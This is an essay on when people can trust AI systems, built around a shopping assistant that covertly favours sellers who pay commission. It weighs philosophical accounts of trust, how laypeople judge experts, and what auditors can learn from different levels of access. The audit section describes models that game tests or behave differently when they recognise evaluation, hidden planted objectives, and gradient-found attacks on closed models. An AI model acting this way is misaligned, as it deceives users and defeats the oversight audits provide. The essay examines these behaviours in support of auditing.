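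Von Eschenbach is also asking when people should trust a system, not what makes them trust it. Freiman, McAndrews and colleagues (2025), in *‘Opacity’ and ‘Trust’*, challenge the common belief that less opacity always leads to more trust. Even if they are right, their point doesn't count against him, because insight that lowers a shopper's trust may be what she needs.

### Whether anyone can trust a machine

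One can resist the argument by denying that trusting a machine requires any belief about its motives. Andrea Ferrario and colleagues take this view, as Durán and Pozzi explain. A doctor might at first check a medical AI system's recommendations to judge its accuracy, then stop checking after enough good results. Ferrario and colleagues call this unmonitored reliance a simple form of trust.

Durán and Pozzi reply that people rely on many things without monitoring them, so it is unclear why giving up monitoring should turn reliance into trust. Few people, for example, test their seat belts before each journey. According to a Montreal AI Ethics Institute summary of his work, the philosopher Mark Ryan calls this mere reliance because it involves no concern for why the trustee acts as it does.

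This disagreement is partly about what "trust" means, and the shopper can use the word for her habit. But a dishonest company has most to gain from her once she stops checking. It could run an honest assistant until its customers stopped comparing prices, then start favouring sellers who pay commission. She would have had no reason to expect her good experiences to continue unless she knew something about the company.

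The opposite reply is that trusting a machine is a category mistake, because machines aren't the kind of thing that can be trusted. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the expert group that wrote the European Union's guidelines for trustworthy AI, called their guiding idea "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) reconstruct the reasoning before rejecting it in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*. On this view, trustworthiness requires good motives, goodwill or respect for moral obligations, and AI systems have none of these. Nor can an AI system be untrustworthy. Ryan concludes that people should speak of "reliable AI" instead.

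The computer scientist Joanna Bryson also worries that companies could escape liability by blaming their software's supposed autonomy. For example, a shopping company accused of favouritism might say that its assistant preferred the £46 kettle.

Metzinger and von Eschenbach agree that trust in a deep learning system is misplaced, but for different reasons. If trust requires goodwill, transparency won't help, because a ranking program that anyone can read has no more goodwill than a neural network. If the problem is opacity, as von Eschenbach thinks, better explanations could in principle solve it. He therefore needs a sense of "acting on our behalf" that applies to things without feelings.

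Georg Starke and colleagues credit AI systems with a weak kind of agency. They borrow the sociologist Bruno Latour's example of the Berlin key, which a tenant can't take out of the lock without locking the door. Because the key helps keep the building secure, they count it as an agent in a minimal sense. On their view, an AI system can have "intentions" in a similarly weak sense, and discriminatory results are a reason to trust those intentions less.

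Durán and Pozzi doubt that agency this thin can support the moral expectations that go with trust. The key seems a good example, since no tenant would want an apology from it. But the shopper may not need the assistant to meet those expectations. She can ask whose interests its aim favours, because an aim in the earlier sense doesn't require feelings. That gives "acting on her behalf" a clear meaning, though failing to do so would not be a betrayal by the assistant.

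### Reliability without insight

Even if an assistant can act on the shopper's behalf in this sense, she may have good reason to believe that it does without knowing how it works. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed *computational reliabilism* for computer simulations, and Durán has since applied it to medical AI. They hold that a reliable process gives people better grounds for belief than an unreliable one, even when nobody can follow its steps. A process is reliable if it consistently gives results of scientific value more often than not.

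Durán and Pozzi describe three kinds of evidence, which they call reliability indicators:

- *Technical performance*, including how well developers collected the data, tested the system and kept its errors down.
- *Scientific practice*, including how far the system draws on established theories and knowledge.
- *Debate among experts and the public*, who question the results, try to repeat them and work out their limits.

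BenevolentAI, a machine learning system for drug discovery, shows how such evidence accumulates. It identified baricitinib as a promising drug against the effects of COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug might increase herpes infections in certain patients, and the team using the system then advised caution for those patients. Doctors therefore had a better idea of when to act on the result, without anyone having to look inside the system.

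Reliabilists also argue that insight is harder to get than it appears. Durán and Pozzi describe an explanation tool applied to a program that classified a 23-year-old man from Vietnam as low-income, despite his $14,000 in capital gains. The tool attributed the classification mainly to his marital status, relationships and education, not his country of origin. That would be reassuring if the tool was right, but a bank might choose a tool whose explanations favour it. Checking the tool with another raises the same doubt about that one. Durán and Pozzi call this the *transparency regress*.

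The regress is less serious than they suggest, because people can test an explanation against the system's behaviour. If the tool's explanation is that marital status mattered, an investigator can change only the marital status and see whether the classification changes. But the investigator then believes the explanation because it passed a test, which supports the reliabilists' view.

Durán and Pozzi acknowledge difficulties with computational reliabilism. A system that is usually right still counts as reliable after it tells a patient with cancer that she is healthy, and it is unclear whether her doctor may keep relying on the system. Researchers also rarely have every relevant indicator of reliability, so they may give too much weight to the few they have.

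For judging whose interests a system serves, the choice of indicator matters most. Suppose two assistants each have 1,000 conversations in which one kettle is better for the shopper than the other. In half of them the better kettle pays commission, and in half the worse one does. Both assistants recommend the better kettle 90% of the time:

| | Mistakes when the better kettle pays commission | Mistakes when the worse kettle pays commission | Overall accuracy |
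|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 50 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 90% |
| Assistant B | 0 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 90% |

All of assistant B's mistakes favour the company, but a published accuracy figure would be the same for both assistants. A reliabilist can detect the difference without understanding either network, by measuring accuracy separately in cases where the shopper's interests conflict with the company's. In those cases, assistant A scores 90% and assistant B scores 80%.

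Von Eschenbach's own example suggests the same. The client could discover what the broker had done by reading a list of his investments and seeing the oil companies on it, without knowing her motives or anything else about her mind. So it seems too strong to claim that good reason to trust someone requires insight into how *and why* they act.

Motives still matter because they help predict what someone will do. A broker who avoids coal because her client objects to it will probably go on avoiding it. One who avoids it because coal shares have done badly may buy them when the price recovers. Their records look the same until then. So a weaker version of von Eschenbach's claim still holds, which is that the client needs evidence of how the broker would act if her interests conflicted with his. Insight into her reasons is often the best evidence, but tests in which their interests conflict also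 provide some. Such tests of AI systems have the weaknesses already described.

### Whose reasons the shopper needs to know

Deep learning may hide a network's reasons, but the reasons that matter for trust may be those of the people responsible for it. The philosopher Margit Sutrop holds that when people talk about trusting AI, they are talking about trusting the individuals and institutions who develop, deploy and use it. On Philip Nickel's similar account, a doctor who lets an AI system answer questions she used to answer herself gives it some of her authority and expects it to work as it should. Her expectations are about the system, but the people who made it have the duty to meet them.

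Durán and Pozzi object that developers can't always foresee what a system will learn, so trusting the system can't simply mean trusting its developers. This is a fair point about blame, which in the shopping assistant's case depends heavily on what the company knew. If the company chose to favour sellers who pay, shoppers can reasonably feel betrayed. If the bias came from raters who liked enthusiastic answers and the company never checked for it, anger at its negligence would be more appropriate. If the company tested carefully and still missed the bias, shoppers might only be disappointed. The advice could be identical in all three cases. The evidence that distinguishes them is mostly in company records, which shoppers can't see because the company keeps them secret, not because of deep learning.

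Von Eschenbach ends up close to this position himself. The conclusion of *Transparency and the Black Box Problem* is that trust in AI should come from making the whole sociotechnical system around it, people and institutions included, more trustworthy. In a hospital, the patient trusts a doctor, who trusts a technician, who can make some sense of the software's explanations. Each of them needs a reason to trust the next. (Whether lay people can judge experts well enough to have such reasons is a separate problem.)

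Institutions do need to earn this trust. Durán and Pozzi mention Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without a medical qualification. Her patients needed somebody to check her degree, and closer attention to her explanations might not have helped them much.

The hospital example is easier than the kettle example, however, because von Eschenbach can assume that everyone involved wants to treat the disease. With the kettle, the shopper wants a good buy, but the company may want commission and the sellers want sales. Giving the company and the sellers a larger role in the account doesn't by itself give the shopper more reason to trust them.

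Schneier (2025), in *AI and Trust*, argues that people regularly confuse trust between individuals with *social trust*, which concerns whether strangers and organisations behave reliably and predictably. He expects AI to increase the confusion and companies to exploit it. An assistant that chats like a friend invites users to trust it as one, when they need social trust. Schneier thinks it is government's job to make social trust possible by giving companies incentives to build trustworthy AI.

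The law imposes *fiduciary duties* on certain advisers, who must show a client loyalty and care beyond what the contract says because they have more expertise or power. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) traces these duties back to Hammurabi's Code and lists health providers and legal and investment advisers among the people who owe them today. Such a duty gives a client some reason to expect loyalty from a broker whose motives are unknown, since disloyalty could have legal consequences. A shop doesn't normally owe its customers that kind of loyalty, and using a chatbot that sounds like an adviser doesn't automatically change this.

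### A separate idea of trustworthy AI

Zanotti and colleagues accept that AI systems have no goodwill but want to keep the phrase "trustworthy AI". They think its purpose is to cover ethical matters that a measure of performance leaves out. The European guidelines list seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including human oversight, transparency and fairness, and accuracy comes under just one of them.

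These matters arise because people make value-laden choices when they design and use a system. Developers decide whose data to train it on, whether it sorts people into two genders or more than two, and how much accuracy to give up for a system that is easier to explain. The people who deploy it decide how much human oversight it gets. For the shopping assistant, somebody also has to decide whether "best" means cheapest, longest-lasting or most profitable for the company.

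Zanotti and colleagues therefore propose two ideas of trust, one for people and one for AI. Both require reliability and something ethical beyond it, and both matter when someone is vulnerable. A person on a rickety ladder trusts a colleague to hold it steady, knowing the colleague has a moral obligation not to let go on purpose. With an AI system, fairness, transparency and respect for users' autonomy take the place of that obligation.

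A critic could object that they save the phrase only by changing its meaning. They reply that the two ideas have enough in common to justify using the same word, and that they aren't proposing a special kind of trust for lifts or thermostats. AI systems make important decisions with considerable independence, often in ways nobody can follow, so people face a kind of uncertainty with them that they don't face with a thermostat.

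This is a reasonable way to use the word, as long as people don't confuse it with the other meaning. A company that advertises its assistant as trustworthy has little reason to correct customers who think this means the assistant cares about them. Even with this definition, the shopper still needs evidence that a particular assistant is fair and transparent.

### An assistant that finds good kettles

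Suppose the assistant is very good at its job. Every kettle it recommends costs less than £50 and lasts for years, as the shopper asked. But when several kettles meet her requirements, it picks one whose seller pays commission. She buys a £46 kettle and likes it, but never learns that a £31 one would also have met her requirements.

If trust is only unmonitored reliance, nothing has gone wrong, because the assistant has done what she expected and she had grounds to stop checking. Computational reliabilism leads to the same conclusion if its indicators measure whether the recommended kettles are good. The indicators can register the fault only if somebody decides that an unnecessary £15 counts as an error, and that decision has to come from outside the theory.

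People who think that trust in machines is a category mistake can still say that a company deceives its customers if it presents its assistant as an impartial adviser but arranges for commission to decide the advice. They have less to say if the bias arose in training and nobody knew about it. They would have no one to accuse of betrayal, and the assistant would still be "reliable" in the ordinary sense, which is the word they recommend for software.

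Von Eschenbach's broker example is the closest to the shopper's complaint, since the broker also does what the client asked in a way that goes against the client's interests or values. But von Eschenbach's argument from opacity applies equally to an honest assistant running on the same kind of network. It shows that the shopper lacks good reason to trust either assistant, but doesn't explain why the one that favours the company is worse. We need his account of acting on someone's behalf to explain that, and this account would still apply if both assistants were transparent.

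On the account that Zanotti and colleagues defend, the two assistants differ even if nobody intended the bias. Under the European principles they cite, people using AI should keep control over their own decisions, and developers should be open about a system's purpose. If the assistant narrows a shopper's choices for a reason she doesn't know about, she loses some of that control. Without assuming that the assistant betrayed anyone, this account explains what is wrong with the assistant, and the normative account of trust explains what is wrong with a company that knows about the bias and lets it continue.

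Secrecy is much of what is wrong here. *Can You Trust AI* (2023) warns that people who depend on AI assistants will need to be sure the assistants aren't "secretly working for someone else", as smart TVs and phone apps already do when they collect data about their owners. If the company said plainly before each recommendation that it favours sellers who pay, and shoppers understood this, they could still rely on its assistant to find a kettle that lasts, and they would know to check the prices of a few others.

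## How relying on experts changes the judgement

Most people who wonder whose interests an AI system serves will never test it themselves, and at best will hear that somebody qualified has. Suppose the shopper reads that an AI expert has examined her shopping assistant and found no sign that it favours sellers who pay commission. She couldn't repeat the expert's tests and might not understand them, so whether she should believe the report depends largely on facts about the expert.

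### Believing on somebody else's word

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that believing an expert's report can be rational even for someone who lacks the expert's evidence. He says he believes that smoking causes lung cancer, and that his car stalls because its carburettor needs rebuilding, without having evidence for either. A layperson may not have gathered the expert's evidence, and may be unable to gather it, judge its merits or even understand it. She can still have good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons. If that weren't enough to make her belief rational, people's beliefs would become less rational as their society learned more, because each person could check a smaller share of what was known.

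Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom wouldn't have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. An AI evaluator who signs a report on the shopping assistant may have relied on a colleague's test software and on the company's own account of its catalogue.

Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A layperson may raise an objection, but she has to let the expert decide whether it is good. He makes an exception if she has reason to think the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test a biased colleague's arguments for themselves. When experts disagree, he thinks a layperson should suspend judgement or admit that she is choosing on a basis that isn't rational.

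This asks for a little too much deference. If the report gives the share of product descriptions that were accurate but never mentions commission, the shopper can see without any training in machine learning that it doesn't answer her question. The exception for bias is also large in her case, because the company may have paid for the report. She has replaced one question about the assistant with several about the expert: whether he could have detected favouritism, whether he would have reported it, what he stands to gain, and whether he was looking for the kind of harm she cares about.

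### How a novice can choose between experts

Goldman (2001) argues in *Experts* that Hardwig makes this reliance sound blinder than it needs to be. Goldman discusses five kinds of evidence a novice might use when two experts disagree: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, other experts' appraisals of the two (including their formal qualifications), their interests, and their track records.

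A novice usually can't judge the technical claims in an argument, but she can notice how the experts respond to each other. If one expert answers every point and the other leaves several unanswered, Goldman thinks this is some sign of who knows more, though he warns that quick and fluent answers may only show good coaching. For example, in the dispute about how GPT-4o ranks the lives of people in different countries, she could see that the format of the question matters, but she would need to know a good deal about language models to judge who is right about what the ranking means.

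Counting the experts on each side is more treacherous than it looks. Let H be the claim that the assistant is honest, and let X and Y stand for two experts' believing it. The weight of their joint opinion is this ratio:

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)]

The left-hand bracket is the weight of X's opinion alone. If Y believes whatever X believes, both probabilities in the right-hand bracket are 1, so Y's agreement adds nothing. It also adds nothing if Y agrees with X 80% of the time whether or not H is true. Y adds weight only if she is more likely to agree with X when he is right than when he is wrong, for example because she ran her own tests or looked hard for flaws in his. Goldman compares uncritical agreement to the opinions of a guru's followers. If ten AI experts read a developer's evaluation of its own model and find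 it convincing, their agreement may add little to the developer's own opinion.

Qualifications have a similar weakness, because they depend on the agreement of the people who award them. They may also certify the wrong skill. A doctorate in machine learning shows that someone can build and study models, but not necessarily that they could detect a £4 commission influencing advice about kettles.

In discussing experts' interests, Goldman cites a study of published analyses of new cancer drugs. Of the analyses sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of the gap may be because companies paid for studies of drugs they already expected to do well. Even so, a reader learns very little from the absence of criticism in a company-sponsored study, because such studies rarely contain any.

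Many of the people who know most about language models work for the companies that build them, or used to. A shopper who ignored all of them would lose some of the best-informed opinions. She can do better by asking which conclusion each expert has an interest in reaching. A rival company's expert would like to find fault with the assistant, so his favourable report is more convincing than one from the staff of the company that built it. Biases that a whole field shares are harder to allow for. Goldman notes that researchers competing for funds may habitually exaggerate how much their evidence proves. Similarly, people who evaluate AI for a living benefit from the belief that evaluation works.

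Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence of expertise. Only an astronomer can now work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether the prediction was right. A novice can therefore confirm that somebody has expertise without acquiring it herself. Similarly, when Volkswagen admitted to cheating, people with no engineering knowledge could see that the engineers who measured its emissions on the road had been right.

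Experts on AI have few records like that. Someone who buys a recommended kettle eventually learns whether it lasts, but may never learn whether commission influenced the recommendation unless someone leaks a document or sues. Developers also replace models so often that an evaluator who was right about one may face a rather different system a year later. Goldman suggests that experts with proven records can vouch for the people they train. This works well in astronomy, but so far few judges of AI systems' values have proven records.

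### Anderson's criteria

In 2011 the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson proposed criteria for judging experts that she thought anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web could apply. A layperson checks whether people have relevant expertise, whether they are honest, and whether they are *epistemically responsible*, which includes answering criticism and letting other experts scrutinize their work. Signs of dishonesty include selecting convenient data and misrepresenting opponents. The layperson then looks for a consensus among the people who pass. Anderson tried the criteria on the claim that humans are causing global warming, and found them easy to apply.

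Climate science suits this method unusually well because thousands of researchers in many countries have worked on one question for decades, and anyone can look up what their scientific academies have concluded. But perhaps only two groups have examined the shopping assistant, and they may have tested different versions. There is no consensus, so the shopper has to judge the individual experts.

In an evening, she can still look up who employs an evaluator, whether he has published his methods, whether he has corrected earlier mistakes, and how he responds to critics. It is harder to tell whether he picked out convenient data, because she would have to know what he left out. Some philosophers object that applying the criteria properly takes the expertise that the novice lacks, and that people who already hold mistaken opinions are the least likely to apply them well. For example, a shopper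 who is sure that all AI companies are crooked may decide that anyone who clears one must be dishonest.

### What a favourable report is worth

Suppose the shopper starts by thinking the assistant is equally likely to be honest or skewed towards commission. An expert is *sound* if he is competent and reports what he finds, and *captured* if he reports whatever suits the company. A captured expert clears every assistant. A sound expert clears an honest assistant 95% of the time and a skewed one 20% of the time, because his tests miss some skew.

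If she is certain that the expert is sound, a favourable report raises her probability that the assistant is honest to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20), or 83%. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that he is sound, she has to allow for both kinds of expert:

- An honest assistant gets a favourable report with probability 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.965.
- A skewed assistant gets one with probability 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.44.

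Her probability of honesty is then 0.965 / (0.965 + 0.44), or 69%. A second favourable report helps, but how much depends on how the two experts are connected:

| Favourable reports | Chance that each expert is sound | Connection between the experts | Probability that the assistant is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100% | – | 83% |
| One | 70% | – | 69% |
| One | 30% | – | 56% |
| Two | 70% | Independent | 83% |
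| Two | 70% | Both sound or both captured | 74% |
| Two | 70% | One just repeats the other | 69% |

Experts might be sound or captured together if they have the same employer or depend on the same company for work. (The 83% and 74% for two reports also assume that sound experts make their mistakes independently. If they all use the same faulty test, a second report is worth less.)

A favourable report should also lower the shopper's confidence that the expert is sound, from 70% to 57%. Captured experts always give favourable reports, while sound experts give them only 57.5% of the time when half of all assistants are skewed. An unfavourable report shows that the expert is sound, because in this example only a sound expert would give one. It therefore lowers her probability that the assistant is honest to about 6%, however doubtful she was about the expert beforehand. So it is worth checking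 whether he has ever published unfavourable findings about a company that was paying him.

She should also ask whether the company chose which report to publish. Suppose it hired three experts, all of them certainly sound, and showed her only a favourable report. At least one of the three would clear a skewed assistant 49% of the time, so seeing that report should raise her probability of honesty to only 67% rather than 83%.

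Di Nucci (2025) argues in *Trusting Experts?* that a corrupt expert isn't an expert at all, because someone corrupted by a drug company, for example, has sold his expertise. On this view experts are always trustworthy, almost by definition, but the shopper still has to find out whether the person who wrote the report is really an expert. Di Nucci also discusses people who do legitimate work on an agenda that their funder has set. If the company asked an evaluator only for the assistant's overall accuracy, the evaluator could report it truthfully and still mislead the shopper, because that figure wouldn't show whom the mistakes favoured.

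### When the experts can't see in either

Even a reliable, independent expert can't read a trained model's aims from its weights, so it might seem that the shopper has nothing to gain by deferring to anyone.

In *Trust and AI*, Kaminski (2023) retells a case that shows what experts can still contribute. Researchers trained several models on the records of 15,000 pneumonia patients to predict which ones were at high risk. A neural network was the most accurate. But a simpler model, whose rules people could read, had learned that patients with asthma were at low risk and could be treated at home. Doctors could explain the pattern. Hospitals watched patients with asthma so closely that fewer of them died, so sending them home would have been dangerous. Rich Caruana, who had built the neural network, assumed that it had learned the same rule and worried about what else it had learned that nobody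 had spotted. He concluded that it should not be used.

Nobody in this story could see into the network, but the experts knew enough to recognise one dangerous rule and suspect there were others, which a patient couldn't have done. Similarly, the experts who examine the shopping assistant can test it where the shopper's interests conflict with the company's, without seeing how it works inside.

Opacity makes experts miss more. In the AuditBench experiments, an AI investigator with its best tool identified planted behaviours 58% of the time. If a sound expert cleared half of skewed assistants instead of a fifth, his favourable report would raise the shopper's probability of honesty to 66%, even if she were sure he was independent. A favourable report from the more capable expert in the earlier example would help her about as much, even with a 30% chance that he was captured.

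Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices, and that their judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true. This is a good reason to be wary of an evaluator who reads 50 conversations and says they seem fair. Bias matters much less in the experiment with two copies of the assistant, because a biased evaluator and an unbiased one would count the same number of £46 kettles. The shopper should therefore give more weight to results that other people could reproduce than to an expert's impressions.

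### Treating the AI as the expert

Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, argues that people already follow expert advice they can't understand, so perhaps they could accept an opaque AI system on the same terms. She thinks AI systems are better compared with experts than with ordinary people, the usual comparison in the debate about double standards. We expect ordinary people to explain themselves in terms that most others can follow. But a doctor can't make her reasoning fully clear to a patient without giving the patient something like a medical education. The patient trusts her anyway, because institutions train doctors, license them and can withdraw the licence.

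Ross adapts Hardwig's conditions for deferring to an expert. An opaque system may be acceptable for an important task if neither people nor transparent systems have done the task on the same scale, no transparent system could do it as well, and nobody could satisfactorily explain the opaque system in the time available. The developers must be unable to explain it, not just unwilling to spend the money.

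The shopping assistant would probably fail this test. Holding a conversation about kettles may require a language model, but a small conventional program could rank them by price, durability and reviews, and anyone competent could check it. Ross is concerned with tasks such as predicting extreme weather or protecting the food supply, where refusing to use an opaque system could lead to deaths.

The comparison with doctors is weakest on track record, which matters most for judging values. Ross acknowledges that society learned which credentials to trust by watching experts succeed over a long time, and that opaque AI has a short and chequered history. She tentatively suggests that epochs, or passes through the training data, might stand in for years. This seems unlikely to work, because a model can go through the same data a thousand times without anyone learning how it behaves in use.

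She also suggests building several models independently, with different designs and data, and checking whether they reach the same decision. This is sound in principle, but it has the same problem as counting human experts. Models from different companies already tend to have similar preferences, and if five of them recommend the £46 kettle, they may all have learned from the same enthusiastic reviews.

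### Who vouches for the expert

The shopper needs a reason to trust the expert, and if another expert supplies it, she needs a reason to trust that one too. Hardwig concedes that someone who ranks experts by asking other experts has only "extended and refined" her dependence. Each extra person also adds a chance of error. If the expert, the colleague who recommended him and the journalist who quoted the colleague are each independently reliable 90% of the time, all three are reliable only 73% of the time.

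Kaminski thinks it is too simple to tell people to listen to experts, because experts disagree, work carelessly and sometimes commit misconduct. Checking their records doesn't solve the problem, since we usually learn about those records from other people, whom we also have to trust. He thinks we can't escape this circle, but that it is less of a problem if we belong to trustworthy networks, whose members' claims support one another.

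Captured experts could support one another's claims just as well as independent ones, so agreement among experts isn't enough. It would be more reassuring if they had something to gain by exposing each other's mistakes, as rival laboratories do. The regress also stops sooner than it seems to, because the shopper can find out for herself whether an evaluator has ever criticised a client and whether a kettle he called durable has started to leak. These checks won't make her certain, but she only needs enough confidence in the expert for his report to be useful. The calculation above shows roughly how useful it is at each level of confidence.

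### What would make the company trustworthy

Experts get much of their information from the company they are judging, so the shopper also has reason to ask whether the company is trustworthy. Philosophers who write about trustworthiness commonly say that a trustworthy person must let others know what they can count on her for, be competent to do it, and be committed to doing it for the people who count on her.

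A company could meet the requirement about assurances by having the assistant display, before it recommends anything, what it is for, what it is bad at, and whether the company earns more from some answers than from others. Competence would have to include knowing how the assistant affects shoppers as well as how to keep it running.

Commitment is the hardest of these to apply to a company. We think less of a friend who keeps her promises only to avoid punishment, because she may stop when nobody is watching. But a company answers to its shareholders, and its managers will never meet most of its customers, so we have to rely more on outside incentives. Voluntary promises are often weak. Researchers who collected more than 160 sets of ethical guidelines for AI found proper enforcement mechanisms in only ten.

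Invented figures show how much the incentives can matter. Suppose skewed advice would earn the company £4 on each of 200,000 sales a year, or £800,000, and discovery would cost it £5 million in lost custom. If the chance of discovery in a year is 10%, the expected cost is £500,000, so a company that cared only about money would skew the advice. At 20%, the expected cost is £1 million, so it would not. Good evaluators can therefore protect shoppers who never read their reports, by raising the chance of discovery. A shopper who knew the company faced such a risk might start with a 70% probability that the assistant was honest. A favourable report from an expert with a 70% chance of being sound would then bring it to 84% rather than 69%. But deterrence works only on favouritism the company has chosen, so it would not affect a bias that arose by accident in training unless the company went looking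 for it.

### Facts and trade-offs

An expert can report facts accurately without having any special authority on what to do about them. Suppose he finds that commission leads shoppers to pay £2 more per purchase on average, and that without it the company would have to charge £1 a month for the assistant. He can check both figures and work out that someone who makes more than six purchases a year would save money by paying the fee, but he can't settle whether it is fair for frequent shoppers to subsidise occasional ones, or how much it matters that the assistant steers people without their noticing.

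Hardwig restricts his argument to claims for which there is evidence, so it gives the shopper no reason to defer on these questions. Ross similarly thinks that even when an opaque system is trustworthy, people must still make the value judgements in each case, because there is no standard measure for weighing competing values. This is difficult for the shopper because experts often deliver factual findings and value judgements together. If an evaluator writes that an assistant is "suitable for consumers", he has reported some findings and also decided that the remaining faults are acceptable.

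The two can't always be separated, because value judgements also enter into the measurements. Somebody has to decide whether an unnecessary £15 counts as an error, and how strict the tests should be. The sound expert in the earlier example clears 95% of honest assistants and 20% of skewed ones. A stricter expert might clear 80% of honest assistants and 5% of skewed ones. His favourable report would raise the shopper's probability of honesty from 50% to 94%, but he would wrongly condemn one honest assistant in five. Which expert is better depends on whether it is worse to clear a skewed assistant or to drive an honest one out of business, and knowing more about machine learning doesn't answer that.

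Experts can make this easier for others by stating where they set the threshold, why, and how the verdict would change if they moved it. A shopper who minds being steered more than the expert does could then accept the expert's measurements but reject the conclusion.

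## What independent auditors can and cannot establish

Auditors can examine only what the company lets them see. Those who can only chat with its shopping assistant have the same access as a shopper, though they have better training and more time. If they can also read the company's commission contracts, they can answer questions that no number of conversations would settle. Before relying on an audit, readers need to know what the auditors saw, who chose and paid them, and who decided what they could publish.

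### What each kind of access can answer

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, discuss two other kinds of access besides black-box and white-box access. *Grey-box access* gives an auditor part of a system's inner workings, such as the probabilities a model assigned to each possible next word. *Outside-the-box access* gives him information about how people developed and deployed the system, including code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. An auditor may also be able to interview staff. Each kind of evidence answers a different question about the shopping assistant:

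| What the auditor gets | What he could learn | What would stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Whether the assistant favoured the £46 kettle in his tests | Why it did so, and whether real shoppers get the same advice |
| Weights and activations | Whether the model tracks commission, and whether this changes its advice | Whether anyone wanted it to |
| Training data and ratings | Whether a lean could have come from product descriptions, raters or rewards for sales | Whether the company noticed |
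| Design documents and internal tests | What the company asked for, what it measured and how it dealt with faults | Whether the documents are complete and honest |
| Staff interviews | Reasons that nobody wrote down | Whether people remember accurately and speak freely |

An auditor needs evidence from several of these rows to conclude that the assistant embodies a value in van de Poel's sense. They could connect the designers' intentions to the assistant's behaviour by finding the instruction that produced the behaviour and checking how the assistant behaves without it.

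No auditor can test every input, and Casper and colleagues give further reasons why outputs alone are not enough. An auditor who sees only outputs can't examine the parts of a system separately. If a filter deletes every answer that mentions commission, the auditor can't tell what the model said before filtering. A developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the fault. The model's explanations of its answers are also often unreliable.

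With white-box access, an auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would alter the output, and use this to find inputs that make the system fail. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on closed models such as GPT-4 by using this method on openly available models. Some of these attacks were gibberish that a human tester would be unlikely to think of. The method helps auditors find out how badly a system could behave, but a shopper worried about favouritism wants to know how it behaves in ordinary conversations.

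Another example in the same paper is closer to her concern. Suppose an auditor worries that a model tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. By chatting with it, he can only collect cases in which it doesn't. With access to the activations, he could train a classifier to guess the user's politics from them. If the classifier couldn't do it, the model probably wouldn't have the information it needed to flatter people in this way. (A better classifier might still succeed where his failed, so this would be good evidence and not proof.)

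White-box access also lets auditors briefly retrain a model to see whether abilities its developer suppressed come back. This matters if the model might help somebody make a weapon. The test shows what people could turn the model into, but gives little evidence about whose interests the model serves now.

Outside-the-box evidence is the most useful for judging a developer's values. According to Casper and colleagues, documents can show why developers chose one design over another, and training details can help trace a risk to a deliberate choice. Internal test reports show how developers responded to what they found. Suppose the shopping company's own test in March showed that commission swayed the assistant's advice, and by June nobody had done anything about it. An auditor could learn this from the company's files but not from the model's weights.

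*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, because testing provides concrete evidence about the particular system under audit and works whatever is inside it. The paper goes too far in saying that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice, since some language models recognise tests and may behave differently during them. But it is right that auditors shouldn't rely on documents alone, because documents show what the company said it wanted, not what users get.

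The two papers are compatible, since one sets a minimum and the other argues for going beyond it. The experiments on planted behaviours give some support for giving auditors wider access. In the blind audit of a model with a hidden objective, the only team that failed was limited to sending the model messages. AuditBench found smaller and less consistent benefits from looking inside models.

### Why developers limit access

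Developers have legitimate reasons to refuse auditors full access. Anyone who copied a model's weights would have the most expensive part of the product and could remove its safeguards. Training methods are trade secrets, and records of real conversations may reveal customers' addresses, debts and health problems.

Casper and colleagues think developers could manage most of the risk of leaks. Developers could keep the weights on their own computers and let auditors run analyses remotely. They could give auditors a mock model and mock data for designing tests, then run the finished tests on the real ones. Or they could bring auditors into a secure room on their premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. Financial auditors already work under confidentiality agreements. Casper and colleagues concede that nobody has yet built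 a remote system that is both secure and flexible enough for thorough audits, because a seemingly harmless request might let somebody reconstruct the weights. But they point out that developers already run a similar risk with their own staff, whom competitors regularly try to hire.

Some reasons for refusing an audit are less respectable. The audit might reveal weak performance or careless management, which could embarrass the company or expose it to lawsuits. A company with this motive would presumably still say it was worried about security, so outsiders can't learn much from its stated reason.

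The security argument against giving auditors access is strongest for the weights, which reveal little about intentions, and much weaker for the documents that reveal the most. Nobody could rebuild the shopping assistant from a commission contract, a list of the figures that managers review each month, or the minutes of a meeting about rankings. An auditor could read all of these in an afternoon at the company's office, though a company with something to hide would be most reluctant to show them.

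As of December 2025, most outside evaluators of the most advanced models had only black-box access, according to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Those who got more usually worked under confidential contracts that gave the developer considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. A few government institutes had seen models' written reasoning or internal documents. Restricted access can also limit a company's own auditors. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) warns that they may be able to confirm what a policy is meant to do but not whether it works.

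### What makers could be asked to state

Companies could also publish information about their systems, which would give auditors definite claims to check. Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022) argue in *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools* that whether something is transparent depends on the audience and the purpose. For *moral transparency*, people need enough relevant and understandable information to work out how a system supports or conflicts with the values at stake. By this standard, publishing the assistant's code might make it more transparent to a programmer but not to the shopper.

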